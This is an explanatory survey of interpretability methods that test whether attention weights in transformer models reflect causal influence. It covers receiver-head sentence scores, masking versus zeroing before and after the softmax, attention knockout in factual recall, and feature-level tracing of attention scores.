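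Even when the full stop carries content, that content came from other tokens. Replacing it with a semicolon might change very little, while hiding its position could cut later tokens off from the summary. In that case, its flow reflects information passing through its position, and the influence belongs to the words that supplied the information. The masking test can't separate these explanations, because hiding a token removes its content, its role in passing information on and its share of attention all at once. Exchanging only the full stop's value vectors with those from another problem would be more informative. If the answer moved towards the other problem's answer, the vectors must have carried content.

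### Scoring whole sentences

Using sentences as the unit avoids having to choose between a statement and the full stop that ends it. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) analysed 20 solutions to mathematics problems this way, all written by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, and half of them reached the right answer.

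For each head, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the attention weights between every pair of sentences, then scored each sentence by the average attention it received from later sentences, excluding the nearest ones. Some heads concentrate their attention on a few sentences, which gives their scores a high kurtosis (a measure of how much a distribution is dominated by extreme values). Bogdan and colleagues call these receiver heads and average their scores for each sentence. Sentences that make a plan, express doubt or check earlier work scored highest, while sentences that carry out calculations scored low.

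The 16 strongest receiver heads largely agreed on which sentences to attend to, with a mean correlation of 0.60. Randomly chosen heads already correlated at 0.45, which means much of this agreement isn't specific to receiver heads. Switching off 512 receiver heads lowered the model's accuracy from 64% to 28%, while switching off an equal number of heads in each layer, mostly different ones, lowered it to 37%. This suggests that the receiver heads matter for reasoning, but it doesn't test whether the sentences they attend to are the influential ones.

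To test that, Bogdan and colleagues measured influence in two other ways:

- **Resampling:** They had the model rewrite the solution 100 times from the start of a sentence and 100 times from just after it. They compared how often the content of each later sentence still appeared, counting only rewrites in which the first sentence had a different meaning.
- **Masking:** They hid a sentence from all later tokens, in every layer and head, and measured how much the predicted probabilities of those tokens changed.

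| Comparison | Mean rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head score and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Receiver-head score and masking | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Masking and resampling | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |

The attention scores agree only weakly with either measure, though the correlation with resampling was positive in 18 of the 20 solutions. Masking and resampling also agree only weakly with each other. (The last row compares effects on pairs of sentences and the others compare one score per sentence, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.) They agreed better, at 0.34, for sentences fewer than five apart. This makes sense because masking mostly captures direct effects, while resampling also includes effects that pass through other sentences. A sentence can therefore have a large influence by one measure and a small one by the other, in which case no attention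 score could match both.

Position also affects the receiver-head scores. Attention to a later sentence is split among more sources, which lowers its score, but the sentences attending to it are closer on average, which raises the score. Bogdan and colleagues saw no sign that this invalidated their findings, but their only correction for it was to leave out the nearest sentences. Position could account for some of the 0.22 correlation if the effects of resampling also change over the course of a solution.

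Some later work has treated the score as more certain than a correlation of about 0.2 supports. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) uses attention through receiver heads to identify influential sentences, and classifies what each sentence does in a separate step. Because the score takes little compute, such a correlation might justify using it to choose sentences for closer testing, but the correlation is too low to establish that any particular sentence influenced the answer.

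## Masking and moving attention to test its causal effect

Bogdan and colleagues often got different estimates of a sentence's influence when they masked it than when they resampled it. Other researchers change the attention weights directly. These experiments test different things, and a token can matter in one but not in another.

### Three causal questions

One can ask what happens to the output when:

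- the input token changes
- a particular reader can no longer attend to the token
- the attention weights change but the vectors they multiply stay the same

Jin and colleagues tested RIFT by changing input tokens. Dong and colleagues tested FlowTracer by preventing all later positions from attending to certain tokens. Jain and Wallace shuffled attention weights while keeping the hidden states fixed.

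Suppose a model reads "The hat is in box O. The jam is in box Z. The jam is in box" and has to produce the next letter. In an early layer, the position of "Z" took in information from the first "jam", so its key now matches a query about jam. In a later head, the last position gives 0.9 of its attention to "Z", 0.1 to "O" and none to the first "jam". If each unit of attention to a letter adds 1 to that letter's score, the model prefers "Z" by 0.8. Different interventions would then have these effects:

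| Intervention | Weights on "O" and "Z" | Preference for "Z" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Replace the first "jam" with "pen" | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Stop the last position from attending to the first "jam" | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Stop "Z" from attending to the first "jam" | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Exchange the weights on "O" and "Z" | 0.9, 0.1 | −0.8 |

The first "jam" determines the answer even though the last position never attends to it. Its information passes through the position of "Z", where it changes a key and therefore the attention weights. Blocking a position's attention to a token can thus have a large effect or none, depending on the position.

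Attention sinks can show the opposite pattern, since replacing them may matter little while blocking access to them does great damage.

Other parts of the model can also compensate for an intervention. Kadem and Zheng warn that removing one component may change little if other components are redundant with it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, saw signs of compensation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To stop the model from repeating a name, they had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of its heads. When they held the attention patterns of all other heads fixed, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, a head in a later layer starts to. The model may therefore have been using a connection even if blocking it alone has little effect.

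### Masking before or after the softmax

Suppose a reader gives three sources weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a researcher wants to remove the first source. Setting its weight to zero after the softmax leaves 0, 0.3 and 0.1, which sum to 0.4. Setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax gives 0, 0.75 and 0.25. As *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) shows, masking before the softmax is the same as zeroing after it and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one. (A score of zero wouldn't remove the source, because exp(0) is 1.)

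Zeroing a source's attention weight after the softmax tests what its value vector added, with the rest of the head's output unchanged. Masking the source before the softmax tests what would happen if the reading token couldn't attend to it, so it removes the source's contribution and also increases the weights on the other sources. For a source with weight a and value vector v, zeroing changes the head's output by −a v. Masking changes it by a/(1 − a) × (o − v), where o is the original output. CAOTE's eviction score is the length of the change from masking.

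With one-dimensional values, either method can miss an effect that the other detects:

| Values of the three sources | Original output | First source zeroed after | First source masked before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 0, 4, 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 3.5 |

When all the values are 2, the other sources can fully replace the first one, so masking has no effect. When the first value is 0, as it nearly is for many sinks, zeroing has no effect, but masking more than doubles the output.

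Gradients with respect to the weights ignore this competition between sources, but gradients with respect to the scores include it. If g(j) is the gradient for the weight of source j, the gradient for its score is

a(j) × (g(j) − Σₘ a(m) g(m))

When the values are 2, 2 and 2, moving attention between them leaves the output at 2, so every score has a gradient of zero. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this attention self-repair. A method that relies on score gradients may overlook a head that matters as a result.

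Whether one rescales the remaining weights also affects how many tokens a model seems to need. Suppose the kept tokens have total weight M and weighted mean value μ_S, and the removed tokens have weighted mean value μ_T. Removing tokens then changes the head's output by (1 − M)‖μ_T‖ without rescaling and by (1 − M)‖μ_S − μ_T‖ with it, so rescaling helps when the two means are similar. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) found that rescaling could substantially reduce the number of tokens needed to preserve a model's answers, though the reduction varied between models. A small set of tokens can therefore preserve the answers because it contains the useful tokens, or only because its weighted mean value is close to that of the full set.

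Researchers can also swap two weights after the softmax, as *Local Gains and Fixed-Assignment Set Losses in Shared Set Decoders* (2026) does. Swapping the first and last weights in the example gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. This is a cleaner test of where attention goes than removing a source, because the total stays at one and the middle source keeps its weight.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, compared several interventions in π0.5, a robot-control model that plans 50 actions at a time, with one token for each. Earlier work had described the first and last action tokens as sinks because they receive extra attention. Over 250 simulated kitchen episodes, masking these two tokens before the softmax raised the success rate by 3.2 percentage points and setting their value vectors to zero raised it by 2.8, but neither change was clearly different from zero. Replacing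 the direction of their value vectors with the direction from another observation lowered success by 3.2 to 7.2 points, depending on the observation used.

The same replacement on two tokens near the start of the plan lowered success by 28.4 points. The comparison with the last token isn't quite even, because the robot carries out only the first five actions of each plan, which include both of the early ones but never the last. Zeroing tests whether the model needs a token's content, while replacement tests whether the wrong content does harm.

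### Attention knockout in factual recall

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) proposed attention knockout to find out where a model retrieves facts. They gave GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers) prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the correct answer is "Apple". They used only prompts that each model completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J. In each test, they stopped the last position from attending to a group of tokens in every head of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 or five in GPT-J. They then measured the relative change in the probability of the answer.

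Blocking the last position's attention to the subject, "Beats Music", in the middle to upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words lowered the probability by 35 to 45%, in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues concluded that the last position first takes in what the prompt asks about the subject and later extracts the answer from the subject's position.

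By then, the vector at the subject's last token contains much more than that word. Close to half of the top 50 tokens are associated with the subject when the vector is converted into a ranking of possible next tokens. Most of this information came from the early feed-forward blocks, not from the prompt. The 60% fall shows that the model needed to read from those positions, but not how much each word mattered. "Beats" could affect the answer through the vector at "Music" even if the last position never attended to "Beats".

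Geva and colleagues describe their method as zeroing out attention, but they set the mask to minus infinity before the softmax, which increases the remaining weights. Some of the fall in probability could come from this extra attention to other tokens. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) adapts the method to Mamba models, which have no softmax and so don't redistribute attention. An equal fall in a transformer and a Mamba model therefore wouldn't necessarily mean the same thing.

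Recent studies use controls to address this problem. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) examines how a model chooses between options that each have a marker, a name and a description. It blocks one type of connection at a time, such as from a marker to its own description, and compares the effect with that of blocking other types in the same layers. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) blocks attention from an identity to a cultural item associated with it, but only in selected heads. As a control, it blocks attention to the same item from an identity not associated with it. These controls test whether an effect is specific to one connection, but the connections may differ in weight. Blocking a weight of 0.6 moves far more attention to other tokens than blocking a weight of 0.05, so a good control should also use a connection of similar weight.

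The choice of layers also matters. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) set the keys and values of a trigger phrase to zero, one layer at a time, and found that the model's access to the phrase mattered mainly in layers 0 and 17. Once another position has read the phrase, its residual connection carries the information upwards without any further attention to the phrase. Blocking the phrase only in later layers could then wrongly suggest that it had no influence. (A zeroed key gives a score of zero, so the phrase can still take some attention, although its zeroed value adds nothing.)

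*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) also found that the effect of a knockout depended on which part of the prompt and which layers it covered. The study measures the change in the answer's average log-probability as a percentage of the original value's size. A fall of 0.5 therefore counts as 100% if the original value was −0.5, but only 25% if it was −2. This makes models that are confident before the knockout seem more sensitive to it.

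### Moving attention to other tokens

Knockout removes a connection entirely. To test whether the *amount* of attention matters, researchers can instead move some of it to other tokens. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant of up to 2 to the attention scores of all articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, in every layer and head of GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two Llama 3.2 models. If attention to these function tokens helps a model use earlier text, this change should have improved its predictions.

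With the largest constant, average attention to function tokens five positions back rose by between 16% (from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B) and 24% (from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in the smaller Llama model). The predictions of GPT-2 and the smaller Llama didn't improve significantly at any distance. OPT-1.3B's predictions improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances but got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. The larger Llama's predictions got worse by up to 5 points.

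The result is evidence against treating a small increase in average attention as a sign of greater influence. It doesn't show that attention has no effect, because the intervention moved only a little attention. Adding 2 to a score multiplies a token's weight relative to unaffected tokens by about 7.4, yet the average rose by only about a fifth. Perhaps function tokens already had most of the attention in the heads that contribute most to this average.

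Dangal and Shakya checked the increase only at a distance of five tokens, although many of their null results concern distances of 40 to 90. They ran each Llama experiment with only two random seeds. The larger Llama's worst result came with a constant of 0.1, which can barely have moved any attention, so that result may be noise.

They also changed the text by inserting commas at likely clause boundaries. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, this lowered the probability of the target word by 0.007, while inserting random words at random positions lowered it by 0.029. They argue that a new comma helps because the model computes a new vector for it, whereas extra attention only increases the use of existing vectors. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The commas and the random words went into different places, and a constant added in every layer also changes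 the vectors in later layers.

Increasing attention to the relevant part of an input doesn't necessarily improve answers. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) took attention away from sinks in models that read images and text, and spread it over the other image tokens. Attention to the relevant part of the image rose by a factor of up to 2.6 in Qwen3-VL-8B and doubled or tripled in InternVL3.5-8B, but accuracy stayed flat. The outputs did change somewhat, as agreement between the edited and original models ranged from 0.89 to 0.97. Accuracy can therefore stay flat even when moving attention affects the outputs, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others.

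Attention clearly matters in the robot model. Zheng and colleagues kept each reader's total attention to the action tokens fixed but divided it equally among them. The success rate fell to 3–4%, and shuffling the weights was just as harmful. They also replaced each reader's weights with an average profile from other tasks, which depended only on the distance between tokens. The success rate was then 42.7%, compared with 38.7% for the original model. Success evidently depends on roughly the right pattern over distance, but not on the exact weights the model computes for each situation.

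None of these experiments fully isolates the effect of the attention weights, because changing one layer's weights alters the vectors that enter the next layer, and therefore that layer's keys, queries and values. To hold all the vectors fixed, researchers have to limit the test to the output of a single layer. Jain and Wallace could do this because their networks had only one attention layer.

Attention and behaviour can also diverge when researchers change the text instead of the attention weights. Santana and Vico (2026), in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, gave a Qwen3.5 model a broken tool and then sent it a supportive message saying it could stop. The model gave up on 36% of 50 tasks. A scrambled version of the message received more attention (0.55 instead of 0.43), but the model gave up on only 8% of tasks, the same as with no message.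 They measured attention in only one layer, so this is a small example of high attention without a matching effect.

### What fixed attention patterns leave out

Many attribution methods hold attention weights fixed at their values from the original run. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) does this to build attribution graphs. The nodes are mostly features, which are directions in a model's vectors that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as the name "Sally". The edges show how much each feature contributes to later ones. With the weights fixed, attention is linear, and the total contribution of one feature to another is a sum over paths, as in rollout, but this sum keeps the heads separate and includes their value and output matrices.

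Such a graph shows what attention carried between positions but not why the model attended there. In the jam example, replacing the first "jam" changes the key at "Z" but not its value. With the attention weights fixed, the calculation would show no effect, even though the replacement removes the whole preference for "Z". Rollout, contribution weights and information flow routes have the same limitation, because they also take the attention weights as given.

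Ameisen and colleagues found cases of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows a direct connection from the first "Sally" to the output but doesn't show why the model attended to that name. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the model's answer, "B", to the letter B in the question but doesn't show how the model identified B, 1945, as correct.

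### Tracing attention scores to features

Kamath and colleagues extended the graphs to cover this missing step. An attention score depends on the reader's vector x(i) and the source's vector x(j) through a matrix W, which combines the query and key matrices. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

s(i,j) = x(i)ᵀ W x(j) = Σₐ Σ_b fₐ(i) f_b(j) uₐᵀ W u_b + remaining terms

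Here uₐ is the direction of feature a, and fₐ(i) is its strength at position i. The remaining terms come from biases and from parts of the vectors that the features don't capture. If feature a has strength 2 at the reader, feature b has strength 3 at the source, and uₐᵀ W u_b is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score.

In the Aunt Sally example, some heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the first "Sally" only in the attention-score calculations of selected heads, leaving those heads' value vectors unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. This is good evidence that the feature influenced the output by directing attention.

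For the question about World War II, they found that a "correct answer" feature on the option 1945 attracted attention. To test this, they weakened the feature on that option and added it to the wrong ones.

In another case, the model had to say whether a banana is yellow or red. Some heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and others when it didn't. Adding a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one where these heads formed their queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Averaging attention across the heads could give "banana" the same score in both cases and hide the difference that decides the answer.

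These are a few selected cases, and a head may do something else on other prompts. In a 2026 Transformer Circuits Thread article on a tool called HeadVis, Anthropic researchers warn that a head's behaviour on a specific dataset can look quite different from its behaviour on a broad range of text.

Explaining a score also doesn't fully explain a weight, because sources compete in the softmax. Suppose one pair of features adds 3 to the scores of two names, and another pair adds 1 to the first name only. The scores are then 4 and 3, which give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Removing the first pair leaves the weights unchanged, even though it contributes most to both scores, while removing the second makes the weights equal. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that they still have to look for this competition by hand.

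*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) accounts for competition by passing credit for an output back through the softmax. The credit for a score is a(i,j) × (v(j) − μ(i)) · t, where μ(i) is the head's weighted average value and t is the direction that favours the output. The credit is zero when the source's value equals the average, as in Lopardo and colleagues' gradient formula. The method then divides the credit between the reader's query and the source's key.

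*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACC++, a method for finding which earlier signals made a head attend to a given token. ACC++ splits the vectors of the reader (the attending token) and the source (the attended token) into the outputs of earlier components, and splits each output into directions that the head's scores depend on. It ranks these signals by their estimated effect on the attention weight, then removes them one after another, recomputing the softmax over all sources each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. Repeating this for the heads that sent the signals produces a graph for the prompt.

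ACC++ gave much smaller graphs than the previous version. On prompts where Gemma 2 2B had to name whichever of two people the text mentioned only once, the average number of connections fell from 7,086 to 215. Franco and colleagues also had a language model write a short description of each signal. The description matched the signal's strongest examples better than it matched random ones for 63% of signals in GPT-2, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma, the largest of the three models. This is a low bar for an explanation. ACC++ also removes signals greedily, so it might not find the smallest set that explains a weight.

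Other methods describe attention with features. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) identifies the features at two positions that made a head attend from one to the other. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns such pairs of features into rules, in which one feature followed by another makes some output feature more or less likely. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) removes a feature from the vectors that form a head's queries, keeps the keys fixed and records the largest change in the attention pattern over a million tokens, which may be far from typical.

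Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid training a separate set of features. They choose a property in advance and compare queries q and keys k that match on it with ones that don't:

ΔC = E[q kᵀ | match] − E[q kᵀ | no match]

The main directions of this matrix show where the head represents the property. Lee and colleagues applied this to prompts similar to the one about jam, with nine objects in nine boxes. Some heads in Llama 3.1 8B found the right box partly by the object's name and partly by its place in the list. Swapping the name and place components between the keys of two boxes moved most of the attention from one box to the other, while swapping random components of the same size had almost no effect.

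Lee and colleagues could then split each attention score into a part due to the name, a part due to the order, and an unexplained remainder. If the two properties share some directions, the split depends on which one they remove first. The method also can't find a property that nobody thought to test. These interventions show what directs a head's attention, but not how much the model's answer depended on it, because Lee and colleagues measured only the attention.
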